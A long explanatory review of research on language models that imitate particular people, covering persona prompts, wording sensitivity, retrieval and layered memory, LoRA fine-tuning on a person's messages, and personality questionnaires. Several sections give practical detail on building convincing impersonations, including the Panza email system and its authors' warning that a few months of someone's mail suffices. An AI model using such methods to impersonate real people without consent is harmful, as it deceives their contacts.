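# Language models that imitate particular people, and how much their output depends on the persona description

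## What it means for a language model to take on a person's persona

A large language model is a program that continues text. If the text begins with a description of a person and an instruction to answer as that person would, the model will fill in a survey, write an email or chat in that person's name. The text that specifies whom to imitate is the *persona description*. It may be a single line ("You are a retired teacher") or a full interview transcript. When the material comes from one real person and the model has to respond as that person, researchers call the result a *digital twin*, or sometimes a clone. Engineers had long used "digital twin" for software replicas of machines.

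A model that imitates a person should give answers that reflect what is particular to that person. Its answers should also stay the same when only something irrelevant changes, such as the layout of the description. These two requirements are easy to confuse.

### How a description changes an answer

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a language model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). The w's are tokens, meaning words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given the text so far, w₁ … wₙ, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Software draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats. Every later probability therefore depends partly on any description at the top of the text.

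The description pushes the probabilities in a sensible direction because of the text the model was trained on. In pre-training, the first phase of building a model, the model learns to predict how books, news articles and web discussions continue. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that predicting the next post in a forum thread requires simulating the people who post there, with their goals, temperaments and writing styles. A passage that introduces a devout farmer tends to continue with things a devout farmer might say, so a model that has learned this pattern assigns those continuations a higher probability after such an introduction.

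For a question with a fixed set of answers, the quantity of interest is

p(answer | question, persona description),

the probability of an answer given both the question and the description. Suppose the question is whether to leave a safe job for a better-paid one that may vanish within a year. With "You are comfortable with risk" in the description, a model might put 0.8 on yes and 0.2 on no; with "You avoid risk", 0.3 and 0.7. (The numbers are invented.) One answer alone cannot show how much the description mattered, so Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, compare two prompts that differ in a single attribute. For each prompt they take the log odds, log p(A) − log p(B), and then subtract one from the other. Here that gives log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.3/0.7), or about 2.2. Zero would mean that the attribute made no difference.

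The *generic model*, which serves as the baseline, is the same model with no information about the person. After pre-training, developers train the model further to respond as a helpful assistant. Marks and colleagues argue that this assistant is itself one of the characters the model has learned to simulate, in a much refined form, though they are unsure how complete that account is. If it is roughly right, a description of another person has to shift the output away from that character's habits.

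### A type, a trait profile and a living person

The word "persona" covers at least three things in this literature. One is a type of person, such as "a retired teacher". In *From Persona to Personalization*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this a demographic persona and observe that models rely on statistical stereotypes to play one. They put personality types in the same category, but a trait profile such as "very extraverted" is worth treating separately because it has its own test. In PersonaLLM, Jiang and colleagues assigned the model a profile, gave it a personality questionnaire and checked whether its answers matched the profile.

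A particular living person is harder to imitate. Chen and colleagues have a separate category for celebrities and fictional characters. The training text may contain a great deal about them, but it probably contains almost nothing about a private individual, so the persona description has to supply nearly all the information.

A language model that can act out a stated set of personality traits can't necessarily imitate a particular person. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral complete a 60-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). When the prompt contained a person's actual trait scores, GPT-4 gave answers consistent with them, most clearly for extraversion and neuroticism. When it contained the person's Facebook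 posts instead, the models' answers were not consistently better than their answers with no posts at all. For people at the extremes of a trait, the models often stayed near the middle of the scale. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models may get more out of the posts, but inferring a trait score from someone's posts is still much harder than acting out a stated one.

Imitating a living person also involves style, since a model can give the person's opinion without sounding like them. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) sets the task of finding the person's most likely reply to a new message, given their history of posts and conversations. It scores the reply's content (opinions, memories and reasoning) separately from its style (vocabulary, tone and sentence structure).

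### Speaking as the user and adapting to the user

Much work on personas has nothing to do with imitation. Tseng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs*, distinguish role-playing, in which the persona belongs to the model, from personalization, in which it belongs to the user. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, make nearly the same distinction between *personalized* agents, which are tools customized for the user, and *personal* agents, which replicate the user. A *user profile* is the information a model has about the person it is answering, as opposed to the person it is imitating.

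A model can use the same description of a person to speak as her or to adapt its answers to her. Suppose the description says that a woman is vegetarian and never uses capital letters. If a colleague proposes a steakhouse, a model speaking as her might reply, "not really my place, thai instead?" If she asks where to eat, a model adapting to her would list restaurants with good vegetarian menus, using normal capitalization. Chen and colleagues put both digital clones and personal assistants in one category, the "individualized persona", so the term alone doesn't show which of the two a study examined.

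Assistants and digital twins are also judged by different standards, which sometimes conflict. An assistant asked about the surcharges that shops add to a bill should answer correctly whoever is asking, but the twin of someone who doesn't know the answer should get it wrong. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, compared people with their twins in 19 new studies and found that on questions with an objectively correct answer, the twins tended to show perfect knowledge that their human counterparts lacked.

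### Rewording a person and changing a person

Suppose we ask a language model to imitate Ilse, an invented nurse, and say whether the city should charge drivers for entering the centre. One description of her reads: "You are Ilse, a 58-year-old district nurse. You have no car and cycle to work." Another reads: "Name: Ilse. Age: 58. Job: district nurse. Car: none. Commute: bicycle." Both contain the same facts, so the model should give the same answer. It should give a different answer for a second nurse who is identical except that she drives forty kilometres to work from a village with no bus, because she would have to pay the charge.

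*Wording sensitivity* is the change in output when the same facts about a person are phrased or formatted differently, and it is usually unwanted. *Content sensitivity* is the change in output when the facts themselves change, and whether it is wanted depends on the question. If the question is about the road charge, a change to Ilse's commute can reasonably change the answer, but changing her favourite colour from green to red should not.

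Irrelevant details in a persona description can change a model's output. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave nine models a name or a favourite colour and tested them on mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. Performance fell by almost 30 percentage points in the worst cases. The study measured accuracy, not resemblance to a particular person, but such details can presumably also affect the opinions a model expresses.

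In practice, wording and content are harder to separate than in Ilse's case. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, sampled 47 papers and found researchers conveying the same identity as "You are a Hispanic woman", as "Think of a Hispanic woman", as a short interview in which she states her gender and ethnicity, or just as "Ms. Hernandez". Unlike "You are", "Think of" invites an answer *about* the woman rather than *as* her, and the surname leaves the model to infer her ethnicity. It is debatable whether these are four wordings of one description or four slightly different descriptions. In the paper's tests, the interview format and the names produced less stereotyped output and opinions closer to those of real survey respondents.

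In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt published psychology experiments with simulated participants. For two of the experiments and two models, they wrote the prompt in three ways that gave the same information. They put the participant's details in a bullet list, running text or an indented block, and also varied the surrounding instructions. These changes shifted agreement with the human findings by 1.3 to 13.3 percentage points. Changing the kind of participant specification, from none at all up to a backstory, shifted it more in all four combinations of experiment and model, by 3.2 to 24.4 points. In these tests, the kind of specification mattered more than the phrasing, though 13 points is a large shift when the information stays the same.

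### Ignoring the person, or reacting to the phrasing

A model that gives the same answer for every person it imitates has no wording sensitivity, but it is useless as a twin because it lacks *individuation*. Individuation is the degree to which a twin's answers follow the particular person rather than the average person or a demographic type.

Such a model can still score well. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) splits each answer into the average human answer to that question and the individual's deviation from it. Suppose the average support for the road charge is 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, with Ilse at 85 and the other nurse at 55. A model that outputs 70 for both misses each by 15 points, which on a common measure (100 minus the error) counts as 85 per cent accuracy, even though the model has not distinguished between the two women at all. In four real datasets, predicting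 the average for everybody beat the language models' tailored predictions every time, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. The models' predicted deviations accounted for only 1.8 to 10.8 per cent of the variation in the real ones.

The little the model got right did come from the descriptions. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned one dataset's predictions to the wrong participants, the share of variation explained dropped from 4.44 per cent to almost zero.

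Peng and colleagues reached a similar result by comparing twins with the generic model. Twins given a person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions scored 0.748 on accuracy, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.734 for the generic model and 0.629 for random answers. Across people, the correlation between twin and human answers averaged about 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the generic model. In their Bayesian explanation, the generic model acts as a prior, and the personal data updates it too little.

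In the opposite failure, the results change even though nothing about the person does. Guerra-Solano and Li (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, gave small open models multiple-choice questions under 41 personas, each in 48 settings that varied the persona's wording, the question's format and the temperature (how randomly the model picks tokens). Of the questions that a persona got right in at least one setting, Qwen2.5-14B missed about 53 per cent in some other setting, and it was the steadiest model on this measure. With 48 tries at each question, some right answers are luck, which inflates the figure. But the question's format caused more of the instability than temperature did, and researchers often choose a format without much thought.

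The same model can respond too little to the facts in a persona description and too much to its layout. If it does, comparing its answers for Ilse, described in prose, with its answers for her colleague, described in a bullet list, mostly measures the effect of the layout.

A model that reacts strongly to facts about a person does not necessarily imitate them well, since a caricature would react strongly too. Zhou and colleagues found that choosing the more responsive of two versions of a model could worsen the fit to human survey answers. Adjusting the temperature largely removed this loss of fit but did not correct errors in how the model ordered the groups. The model's answers have to change in the right direction and by about the right amount, and both can be checked only against data from people.

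### Why people build them, and how they test them

Wellyanto and colleagues imagine software that answers your email as you would, a dating service that simulates thousands of first dates for you, and a chat window where your grandchildren could ask your advice after your death. Social scientists want simulated respondents for piloting surveys and rerunning experiments, and companies want simulated customers. In *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026), which covers product testing, one revision of a client letter led another by about 17 percentage points in simulated acceptance when the prompts included persona descriptions, and trailed by about 16 when they didn't. The researchers also assembled the two sets of prompts differently, so the missing descriptions may not explain the whole reversal, but a company that trusted the simulation would have picked a different letter in each case.

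What the model has to get right depends on the use. Someone piloting a survey may need only the right averages and spread, which would stay the same if the simulated answers were shuffled among the respondents. A program that writes your email has to imitate you in particular, so it would fail if it imitated another person instead. Ahn and colleagues found 52 empirical papers that used simulated respondents. In 35 of them, the researchers checked only averages, and in six they compared the predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions.

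Evidence about how well models imitate individuals comes from several kinds of study. Researchers give personality questionnaires to models with assigned traits. They also give the same questions to people and to their twins, as Peng and colleagues did. Other studies ask friends and colleagues to judge conversations, compare generated messages with ones the person wrote, or change a single phrase or fact in the description. Some researchers then repeat the analysis with other models and prompts to check whether the first result depended on the settings.

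## How a model is made to imitate a particular person

A builder can put information about a person into the prompt, as text before the question, or into the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Text in the prompt works with any model, including those that companies offer only over the internet, and the builder can rewrite it at any time. Training requires access to the weights and a fair amount of the person's writing, but it can change the model's habits that instructions often fail to suppress.

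### Personality scores as adjectives

The shortest persona descriptions of a real person come from a personality questionnaire. A bare score such as "extraversion: 3.8" gives a language model little information, so Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, turned scores into words. They started with 70 adjectives, such as "talkative" and "silent", that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had found to mark the high and low ends of the Big Five traits. They matched these to the five traits and their 30 narrower facets, and a psychometrician added adjectives to fill the gaps, bringing the list to 104.

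Adverbs then set the degree on a nine-level scale. For talkativeness, the scale runs from "extremely silent" through "a bit silent" and "neither silent nor talkative" to "extremely talkative". A prompt for slightly low extraversion tells the model to match a description that includes "a bit introverted, a bit unenergetic, a bit silent", along with a few unrelated sentences about a person's life. The method requires only one questionnaire and a paragraph of text.

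Such a paragraph cannot identify a particular person, because nine levels on five traits allow only 9⁵, or 59,049, different profiles. In a country of 60 million people, about a thousand would share each profile on average, and far more would share each profile near the middle. The profile also leaves out what a person believes, where they grew up and how they spell.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BIG5-CHAT*, object to trait prompts on other grounds. Researchers often take the descriptions from the same questionnaires they later use to test the model, so a good score may show little more than that the model can match one phrase to another. And "You are the life of the party" describes behaviour that a program producing text cannot have. Li and colleagues trained "expert" models on 846,304 Facebook posts, each labelled with its author's trait scores. While the ordinary model writes, software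 combines the two models' scores for every possible next token,

z(combined) = z(base) + γ · z(expert),

and converts the result into probabilities. A larger γ gives the expert more influence. (Activation steering, a related technique, intervenes earlier, on the numbers that pass between the network's layers.) A classifier recognized the intended trait level in 80.4 per cent of the experts' posts and in 59.2 per cent of those that GPT-4o-mini wrote from a trait prompt. The comparison favours the experts, because the classifier had learned from the same collection of posts. For training, Li and colleagues also reduced each trait score to "high" or "low", which makes for a coarser type than nine levels do.

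A language model can also improve the description itself. In each round of *Profile-LLM* (Dai, Shie and colleagues, 2025), one model proposes eight persona profiles, software scores them on questions about everyday situations, and the best three so far go into the instructions for the next round. After 25 rounds, the best profile for neuroticism scored 0.87 out of 1 on the test, compared with 0.43 for the best older prompt. But the procedure selects for the strongest expression of a trait, and most people are moderate on most traits. Stopping early gives some control over the strength, but only for some traits. A model also invents a career, hobbies and values for each profile, so a profile of a living person would be largely fiction.

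### Interviews and survey answers in the prompt

Builders can give a model the full text of a person's interview or long survey rather than a set of scores. They put the text above a new question and ask the model to answer as that person. A Stanford study built twins of about 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. According to Wellyanto and colleagues, the prompt for each twin contains the transcript of that person's interview. Olivier Toubia and colleagues used the raw text of a 500-question survey.

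Putting the whole record in the prompt means that nobody has to train a model or decide which parts of the record matter. Most of the effort comes from the person, who has to sit through the interview or the survey. The rest is computing. Two hours of talk at an ordinary pace is about 18,000 words, and the model has to process all of them for every new question unless the provider stores the intermediate results.

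An interview can supply a person's reasons and life history in their own words, but speech may be a poor guide to how they type. A survey supplies exact positions on many issues but nothing about the person's style. Either record helps only if the model connects it to the new question, and Peng and colleagues' survey-based twins did only slightly better than the generic model.

### Sample messages

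A model needs samples of a person's writing to sound like them. *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet one excerpt of 15 to 38 messages from a real chat, which an experimenter had picked by hand as typical of the person. The prompt also gave the date and the person's name, and told the model that it was human. It said that the excerpt was there to show style and had no bearing on the current conversation.

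An excerpt of that length is enough to show whether someone uses capital letters or splits one thought across four messages. Claude picked up abbreviations and emoji, while GPT-4o and o1 stayed close to polished prose. All three were too enthusiastic. In one chat, Claude matched the person's spelling but not their temperament. It described missing a Christmas party with well-placed texting slang, but the friend at the other end still identified it as AI because there was "way too much enthusiasm".

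Adding samples does not necessarily help. *Panza* (Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues, 2024) prompted GPT-4o with the entire email history of each of two people. GPT-4o's emails scored close to zero on MAUVE, which measures how closely two collections of text resemble each other and has a maximum of 1. All these models date from 2024, and current ones may well follow samples more closely.

Samples can also mislead the model when a habit looks like a mistake. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system to imitate a man who writes "ok2", which is Indonesian slang. The model rendered it as a typo until the researchers added a note naming the expression. A list of such habits, which they call a stylometric profile, is short and identifies which oddities are deliberate.

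### Fetching passages from an archive

Ten years of messages won't fit comfortably into a prompt, and most of them have nothing to do with the question at hand. Retrieval selects a few. Software first cuts the archive into chunks. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When a new message arrives, the software turns the current conversation into a vector q by the same method and compares it with the vector c of every chunk:

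similarity = (q · c) / (|q| |c|).

The value is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The software copies the highest-scoring chunks into the prompt, and the model writes its reply.

Builders choose different settings. Wellyanto and colleagues used chunks of 500 tokens and fetched 50 of them for each reply, and they say they picked these numbers without tuning them. Indexing their archive took about four hours, and each search took about a second. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, fetched at most five passages, rejected any with a similarity below 0.35 and removed near-duplicates. Two builders with the same archive could therefore give a model very different descriptions of the same person.

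With retrieval, the persona description also changes from one question to the next. Rewording a question changes its vector, so the search may return different passages. This creates an additional way for wording to affect the twin's answers, which a twin with a fixed description doesn't have.

Retrieval is good at finding things the person said, such as a verdict on a film, but less good at finding what explains their views. If someone asks a twin of Ilse, the nurse who cycles to work, about the road charge, the search will probably return her messages about traffic and parking. It may miss the ones about her patients, even if her patients are the reason she cares. Some facts are hardly in the archive at all. Wellyanto and colleagues noticed that basic biographical details rarely come up in chats, presumably because friends already know them. Shi and colleagues found that ordinary retrieval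 often returned disjointed or outdated memories, without the surrounding events that would have made sense of them.

### Events, themes and a search from the top down

Shi and colleagues used a memory with three layers. A language model first summarizes each conversation into short dated entries. It then merges entries that are related by time or cause, and finally groups the merged entries under broad themes. For example, it merges entries about several quiz tournaments into a few memories of particular events and teammates, then groups those under the theme "competitive quiz bowl participation (2018-2020)".

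During a chat, a second model, the memory manager, works through this structure before the imitating model replies:

1. It checks whether the memories it fetched last time are enough for the current conversation. If so, it reuses them.
2. Otherwise it goes through the list of all themes and picks the relevant ones.
3. The software opens those themes and shows the more detailed memories underneath. The manager can also search one layer for similar entries.
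4. It collects up to seven memories and condenses them into a summary for the imitating model. If they don't answer the need, it goes back and searches again.

In an earlier version, the manager could choose more of its own steps, but its searches sometimes became very long, so the researchers fixed the sequence. The method requires summarizing the archive in advance and then making several extra model calls for each reply.

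People who knew the imitated person rated how human their conversation partner seemed, from 1 to 7. In conversations that called for personal knowledge, a fine-tuned model averaged 3.50 without memory, 3.94 with ordinary retrieval and 4.17 with layered memory. The standard errors were about 0.3 to 0.55, so these figures give some support for adding a memory but don't show that layered memory is better than ordinary retrieval. On topics that needed little personal knowledge, the model scored slightly lower with layered memory than without memory, 3.19 against 3.48. Shi and colleagues saw models force remembered details into conversations where they didn't belong.

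Summaries also lose a lot of information. The person's phrasing disappears at the first step, and the details that made an event distinctive can disappear too. For example, one entry in Shi and colleagues' sample prompt describes the person as someone who "enjoys attending social gatherings and interacting with his social circle", which would fit most of the study's participants.

### One prompt of 31,000 tokens

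Wellyanto and colleagues combined several of these methods in the system they built for the Personal Imitation Game, a text chat in which a friend has to tell a person from an impersonator. The system used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google has since retired, to imitate the paper's lead author. Each call cost 3.9 cents and used a prompt of about 31,000 tokens, made up as follows.

| Part of the prompt | Tokens | Share | Source |
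|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 1,500 | 5% | The researchers' own text, the same for anyone |
| State of the game | 130 | under 1% | Topic, time left and the chat so far |
| Personality scores | 400 | 1% | A 120-item questionnaire, about 20 minutes |
| Style notes | 600 | 2% | The author's own analysis of his writing |
| Autobiography | 3,300 | 11% | 2,400 words, which he wrote in an hour |
| Retrieved messages | 25,000 | 81% | 50 chunks from an archive of 434,085 messages |

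The instructions ban bullet points and other marks of an AI assistant and tell the model not to invent biographical facts, but they contain nothing about the author it imitates. The model doesn't always follow them, and friends noticed repetition even though the prompt forbade repeated messages. An instruction can also make the imitation worse. The real author would have argued back when a friend insulted him, but the model didn't, possibly because it had to stay on topic.

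The personality scores use a simplified version of the adjective method. Each of the 30 facets gets a score from four questions, and the score selects one of five phrases, such as "gloomy", "a bit gloomy" or "neither gloomy nor cheerful". This conversion makes extreme scores seem milder, because the lowest possible score on a facet is 4 but the prompt presents the scale as running from 0 to 20. Someone who scores 5 in assertiveness is described as "a bit unassertive", even though 5 is only one point above the minimum. The builders thought this part was the least useful and that its main effect was to offset the model's default politeness.

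The style notes list expressions and emoji for the model to use, but give little sense of how often or when in a conversation to use them. Friends complained that there were too many emoji and that a favourite phrase came too early. The autobiography covers subjects missing from the chats, including education, religion and politics. However, it lacks whatever its author chose to omit, and an essay is a poor example of how to write a text message. In the games, the system seldom made up facts, but it also made little use of the facts it had.

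The retrieved messages take up four fifths of the prompt, but much of that text may not be the author's. He sent only 38.9 per cent of the messages in the archive, so if the retrieved chunks have about the same mix, other people wrote some 15,000 of the 25,000 tokens. Their messages give the model context for his replies, but they are evidence about his friends rather than him. Each prompt also probably contains less than half a per cent of the whole archive, which would run to nearly seven million tokens if its messages averaged about 16 tokens, as they do in the archive that Guo and colleagues used.

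Which half per cent is used matters a great deal, because people write differently to different people. An early version that drew only on WhatsApp, where the author talks to his family, was polite and reserved, while one that drew only on the dating app Tinder was aggressively flirty. The final system pooled messages from six platforms, nearly two thirds of them from Facebook Messenger, which may produce a voice he doesn't use with anyone.

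Wellyanto and colleagues did not test the parts by removing them one at a time, so their account of what each part contributed is an impression from building the system. They concede that a prompt without the personal data might produce much of the same result.

### Training on the person's own replies

None of the prompt-based methods changes the model's weights, and the habits of an assistant tend to show through. Fine-tuning changes the weights directly. Shi and colleagues divided each person's message history into conversations wherever more than six hours passed between messages. They removed repetitive, lopsided and overlong material and turned the rest into pairs: x, the conversation up to some point, and y, the reply that the person actually sent. For each pair, training tries to reduce

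loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)],

where y₁ … yₙ are the tokens of the real reply. Suppose the person's reply begins with "cant", without the apostrophe, and the model gives that token a probability of 0.01. Using natural logarithms, it contributes 4.6 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.2, it contributes 1.6. (The numbers are invented.)

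LoRA fine-tuning makes these adjustments without touching the original weights. For a table of weights W, it learns two thin tables, B and A, and the model computes with

W + (α/r) · BA.

The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α is a constant that scales the addition. Shi and colleagues used r = 8 and α = 16. At that rank, a 4,096-by-4,096 table requires training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This saves money and also seems to avoid harming the model's output. Shi and colleagues found that training all the weights led to more random changes of subject, and Guo and colleagues reported that it badly degraded the model's performance.

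The procedure needs little text. Shi and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 500 pairs, 4,000 pairs, or all that were available, about 13,000 on average. A typical reply was about 20 tokens long, so the smallest set contained roughly 8,000 words by the person. The computing cost less than five dollars. With the layered memory added, the model trained on 500 pairs fooled acquaintances about as often as the best prompted model did, and more data improved the results further.

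Fine-tuning mostly captures style, probably because stylistic habits affect the loss far more often than personal facts do. A habit such as dropping apostrophes may appear in thousands of examples, which all push the weights the same way, while the name of someone's sister may appear in only five. A model trained on one person's full history, with no memory attached, told a friend of his that its first expensive purchase had been a 4K camera. The friend took it for the real person, but couldn't remember him ever being interested in photography. The model may have made up the camera, even though its tone of voice was exactly right.

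Training on chats also teaches models some unwanted habits. People who text each other often refer to events outside the conversation, so a real reply can seem unrelated to what came before it. Shi and colleagues suspect this is why their fine-tuned models sometimes switched topics or opinions mid-conversation, which the prompted models did less often.

### Combining training with retrieval

If training supplies the style and retrieval supplies the opinions, a builder would want both. Guo and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, and one volunteer's archive of 72,652 messages spanning about ten years. They asked, for example, whether the volunteer preferred big cities or small ones. The volunteer chose big cities because you meet all kinds of people there. The LoRA model's reply was that both had their appeal, followed by the same question in return. Without LoRA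 training but with a memory system, the model's reply favoured big cities but mentioned sometimes wanting small-town quiet. With both training and memory, the reply was that small cities were too slow. Across 60 prompts, acquaintances generally found the combined systems the most plausible imitations.

When Guo and colleagues extended the history available to their combined system year by year, its replies came to resemble the volunteer's more closely until the history covered about eight years. After that the scores levelled off and dipped slightly, possibly because people change and older material no longer describes them well.

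Panza, the email assistant that Nicolicioiu and colleagues built, also combines training with retrieval, but divides the work between them differently. Its user types a short instruction, and Panza writes the email in the user's style. Training it requires pairs of instructions and emails, but people's sent folders contain only the emails. The researchers therefore generated instructions from the emails, a technique called Reverse Instructions. They asked a language model to summarize each email, in at most three sentences, as an instruction to write it. For example, if a two-line note tells Cheryl that her proposal looks good and suggests discussing it tomorrow, the model produces an instruction to write to Cheryl, approve the proposal and suggest a talk the next day. The researchers then use LoRA or a similar method to train the model to turn each instruction back into the original email.

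The instruction already contains the message, so Panza mostly has to learn how its user would phrase it. Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested this by running models trained for different users on one another's instructions. Each model's emails scored between 0.6 and 1 on MAUVE when compared with its own user's emails, and near zero when compared with anyone else's. All the models scored about equally well on BLEU, which counts words and short phrases shared with the real email. This is unusually clear evidence that each model imitates its own user in particular, though only in style, because the instruction supplies the content.

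Adding retrieval to the trained model at first made its emails less accurate. The model seemed to copy too much from the old emails in its prompt. The researchers solved this by also including retrieved emails in the training prompts, but sometimes leaving them out at random, so that the model could learn when to disregard them.

Panza needs little computing power and few emails. Training usually takes less than an hour on a single gaming graphics card, and a compressed version fits on the free tier of Google Colab, an online computing service. With only 25 emails to learn from, the models reached about 90 per cent of their final BLEU score, and with 75 to 100 they roughly matched it, though their style kept improving with more emails. In a small test, people who knew the writers judged 25 emails of each kind. They found 6 of the genuine emails suspicious, compared with 7 from Panza models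 trained on all the available emails, 8 from models trained on 75 emails and 16 from the Llama model without this training. The researchers warn that someone with access to a few months of another person's mail could imitate that person in the same way.

### Adapters for many users

The small set of weights that LoRA adds is called an adapter, and a company can keep one for each user while all users share the same underlying model. Zhaoxuan Tan and colleagues tried this in 2024 with a method called OPPU, for tasks such as writing headlines in a user's style. However, each new user requires a new training run, and someone who has written very little provides almost nothing to train on.

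Newer work replaces the separate runs with a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) describes one that produces the adapter directly from a written user profile or a user's history, even for people not in its training data. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) adapts the idea to phones. The developer trains the hypernetwork once, on data from many users. On each phone, the hypernetwork condenses the owner's text into a vector, which determines how a set of shared matrices is mixed to form the adapter. The phone stores the adapter, can then delete the hypernetwork, and attaches the adapter to the language model whenever the owner types a request.

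Both papers are about building assistants that suit their users, so neither shows that the method can produce a convincing imitation. An adapter trained on one person's messages can in principle learn a habit that nobody else has. The phone version can only combine what it learned from other people. That may be enough to imitate someone who writes tersely and likes exclamation marks, but perhaps not someone who writes "ok2".

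## Personality questionnaires given to models with assigned traits

Researchers can quickly check whether a language model has taken on a persona by assigning it personality traits and then giving it a personality questionnaire. The check needs no human participants and can use questionnaires that psychologists wrote long ago, but it is rather easy to pass.

### How a questionnaire measures the Big Five

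The Big Five traits come from studies of the everyday words people use to describe one another. Psychologists looked at which descriptions tend to go together and kept finding five broad groups. Openness covers curiosity and an interest in ideas and art. Conscientiousness covers order and persistence, extraversion covers sociability and energy, agreeableness covers kindness and trust, and neuroticism covers a tendency towards worry and low mood. Each trait is a continuous scale, and most people fall near the middle.

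The Big Five Inventory, or BFI, consists of 44 short statements such as "Talks a lot", which people rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The score for a trait is the average over the statements about it. Some statements describe the opposite of the trait, and for these the scorer subtracts the answer from 6. If Ilse, the invented nurse, gives 4 to "Talks a lot" and 2 to a statement about being quiet, the 2 becomes a 4, and her extraversion score on those two statements is 4. With more statements, one careless answer affects the score less. Di Cursi and colleagues gave language models questionnaires of 10 to 300 statements and found that errors tended to be larger and more erratic on the shortest ones.

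Psychologists call a questionnaire reliable if answers about the same trait are consistent and a second sitting gives much the same score. They call it valid if the score reflects the trait, so that people who score high on extraversion do seek out company. Decades of data support the reliability and validity of such questionnaires for people, but that evidence doesn't carry over to language models. Serapio-García and colleagues therefore tested 18 models in 2023, putting a short biography before each questionnaire statement. One biography, reproduced in Discover Magazine's *How to Measure The Personality of Your AI System*, describes someone who likes mushroom ravioli, has a mother who works at a bank, and has a job in an animal shelter. The biographies give a model a character to answer as. They also make its answers vary, which is necessary for testing whether answers to two statements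 rise and fall together.

The questionnaire scores were reliable and valid for some models and some prompts, and the evidence was stronger for larger models and those given extra training in following instructions. Nearly every model people use now is large by 2023 standards and has had that training, so the result matters today mainly for methodology, because it shows that a model's questionnaire scores need to be checked before anyone interprets them.

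### PersonaLLM

*PersonaLLM* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of assigned traits on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each persona description was one sentence that began "You are a character who is" and listed one trait from each of five pairs, such as extroverted or introverted, and agreeable or antagonistic. This gave 32 types of persona. The researchers created ten personas of each type, or 320 per model, and set the temperature to 0.7 so that the ten would differ a little.

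Every persona filled in the BFI. For each trait, the researchers compared the personas at the high end with those at the low end, using

d = (mean score of the high group − mean score of the low group) / standard deviation.

Psychologists usually call a d of 0.8 large. For GPT-4, d ranged from 4.22 for agreeableness to 6.30 for openness, so the two groups hardly overlapped. GPT-3.5's results varied more, with a d of 7.81 for extraversion but only 1.56 for conscientiousness.

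The personas also had to write an 800-word personal story without mentioning their traits. GPT-3.5 mentioned them anyway in about 97 per cent of its stories, and GPT-4 in 32 per cent. Human readers therefore saw only GPT-4 stories that did not mention the traits, one for each of the 32 types. Five people read each story and rated its author on the five traits.

A single reader put the author on the right side of the scale 68 per cent of the time for extraversion, 51 per cent for agreeableness, and about half the time for the other three traits. Readers could also choose the midpoint, which presumably counted as a miss, so these figures may slightly understate what they noticed. The majority view of the five readers was right 84 per cent of the time for extraversion and 69 per cent for agreeableness. The extraversion result is solid. The agreeableness result is suggestive, since 69 per cent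 of 32 stories is 22 right answers, and tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in forty.

Readers' ratings followed the personas less closely when they knew that an AI had written the stories. For extraversion, the correlation between the ratings and the persona's own BFI score was 0.64 among readers who didn't know and 0.42 among those who did. Both groups read the same stories, so part of what readers perceive as personality depends on who they think wrote the text.

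GPT-4 identified extraversion in 97 per cent of the stories, far more often than the human readers did, perhaps because the model writing the stories and the model reading them shared a stereotype. Jiang and colleagues also compared the kinds of words in the stories with those in essays by people who had taken a personality test. Many of the patterns matched. For example, neurotic writers in both groups used more words about anxiety. But the conscientious personas also used more words about achievement, which the conscientious people did not. The comparison is rough because only the essays were stream-of-consciousness writing, but the result fits the researchers' suspicion that models exaggerate an assigned trait.

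*Stories of Your Life as Others* (2026) made the storytelling test harder by using the measured profiles of 290 real people in place of 32 types. Ten models wrote a life story from each profile, and three other models tried to recover the trait scores from the stories alone. The recovered scores correlated with the real ones at 0.75 on average. This was about 85 per cent of the agreement between people's own scores on two occasions, which the researchers treated as the human ceiling. Nine of ten features that the researchers coded in the stories also correlated with the same features in the participants' real conversations, which the models had never seen. This suggests that a trait profile carries some information about how a person talks, though language models both wrote the stories and scored the traits.

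### Why agreement with an assigned trait is weak evidence

A model that is told it is extroverted and then asked whether it talks a lot can answer in character just by matching the two phrases. This probably explains the very large effect sizes (d) in PersonaLLM. Real extroverts disagree with some of the statements about extraversion, because their answers also reflect their other traits, unusual past experiences and passing moods.

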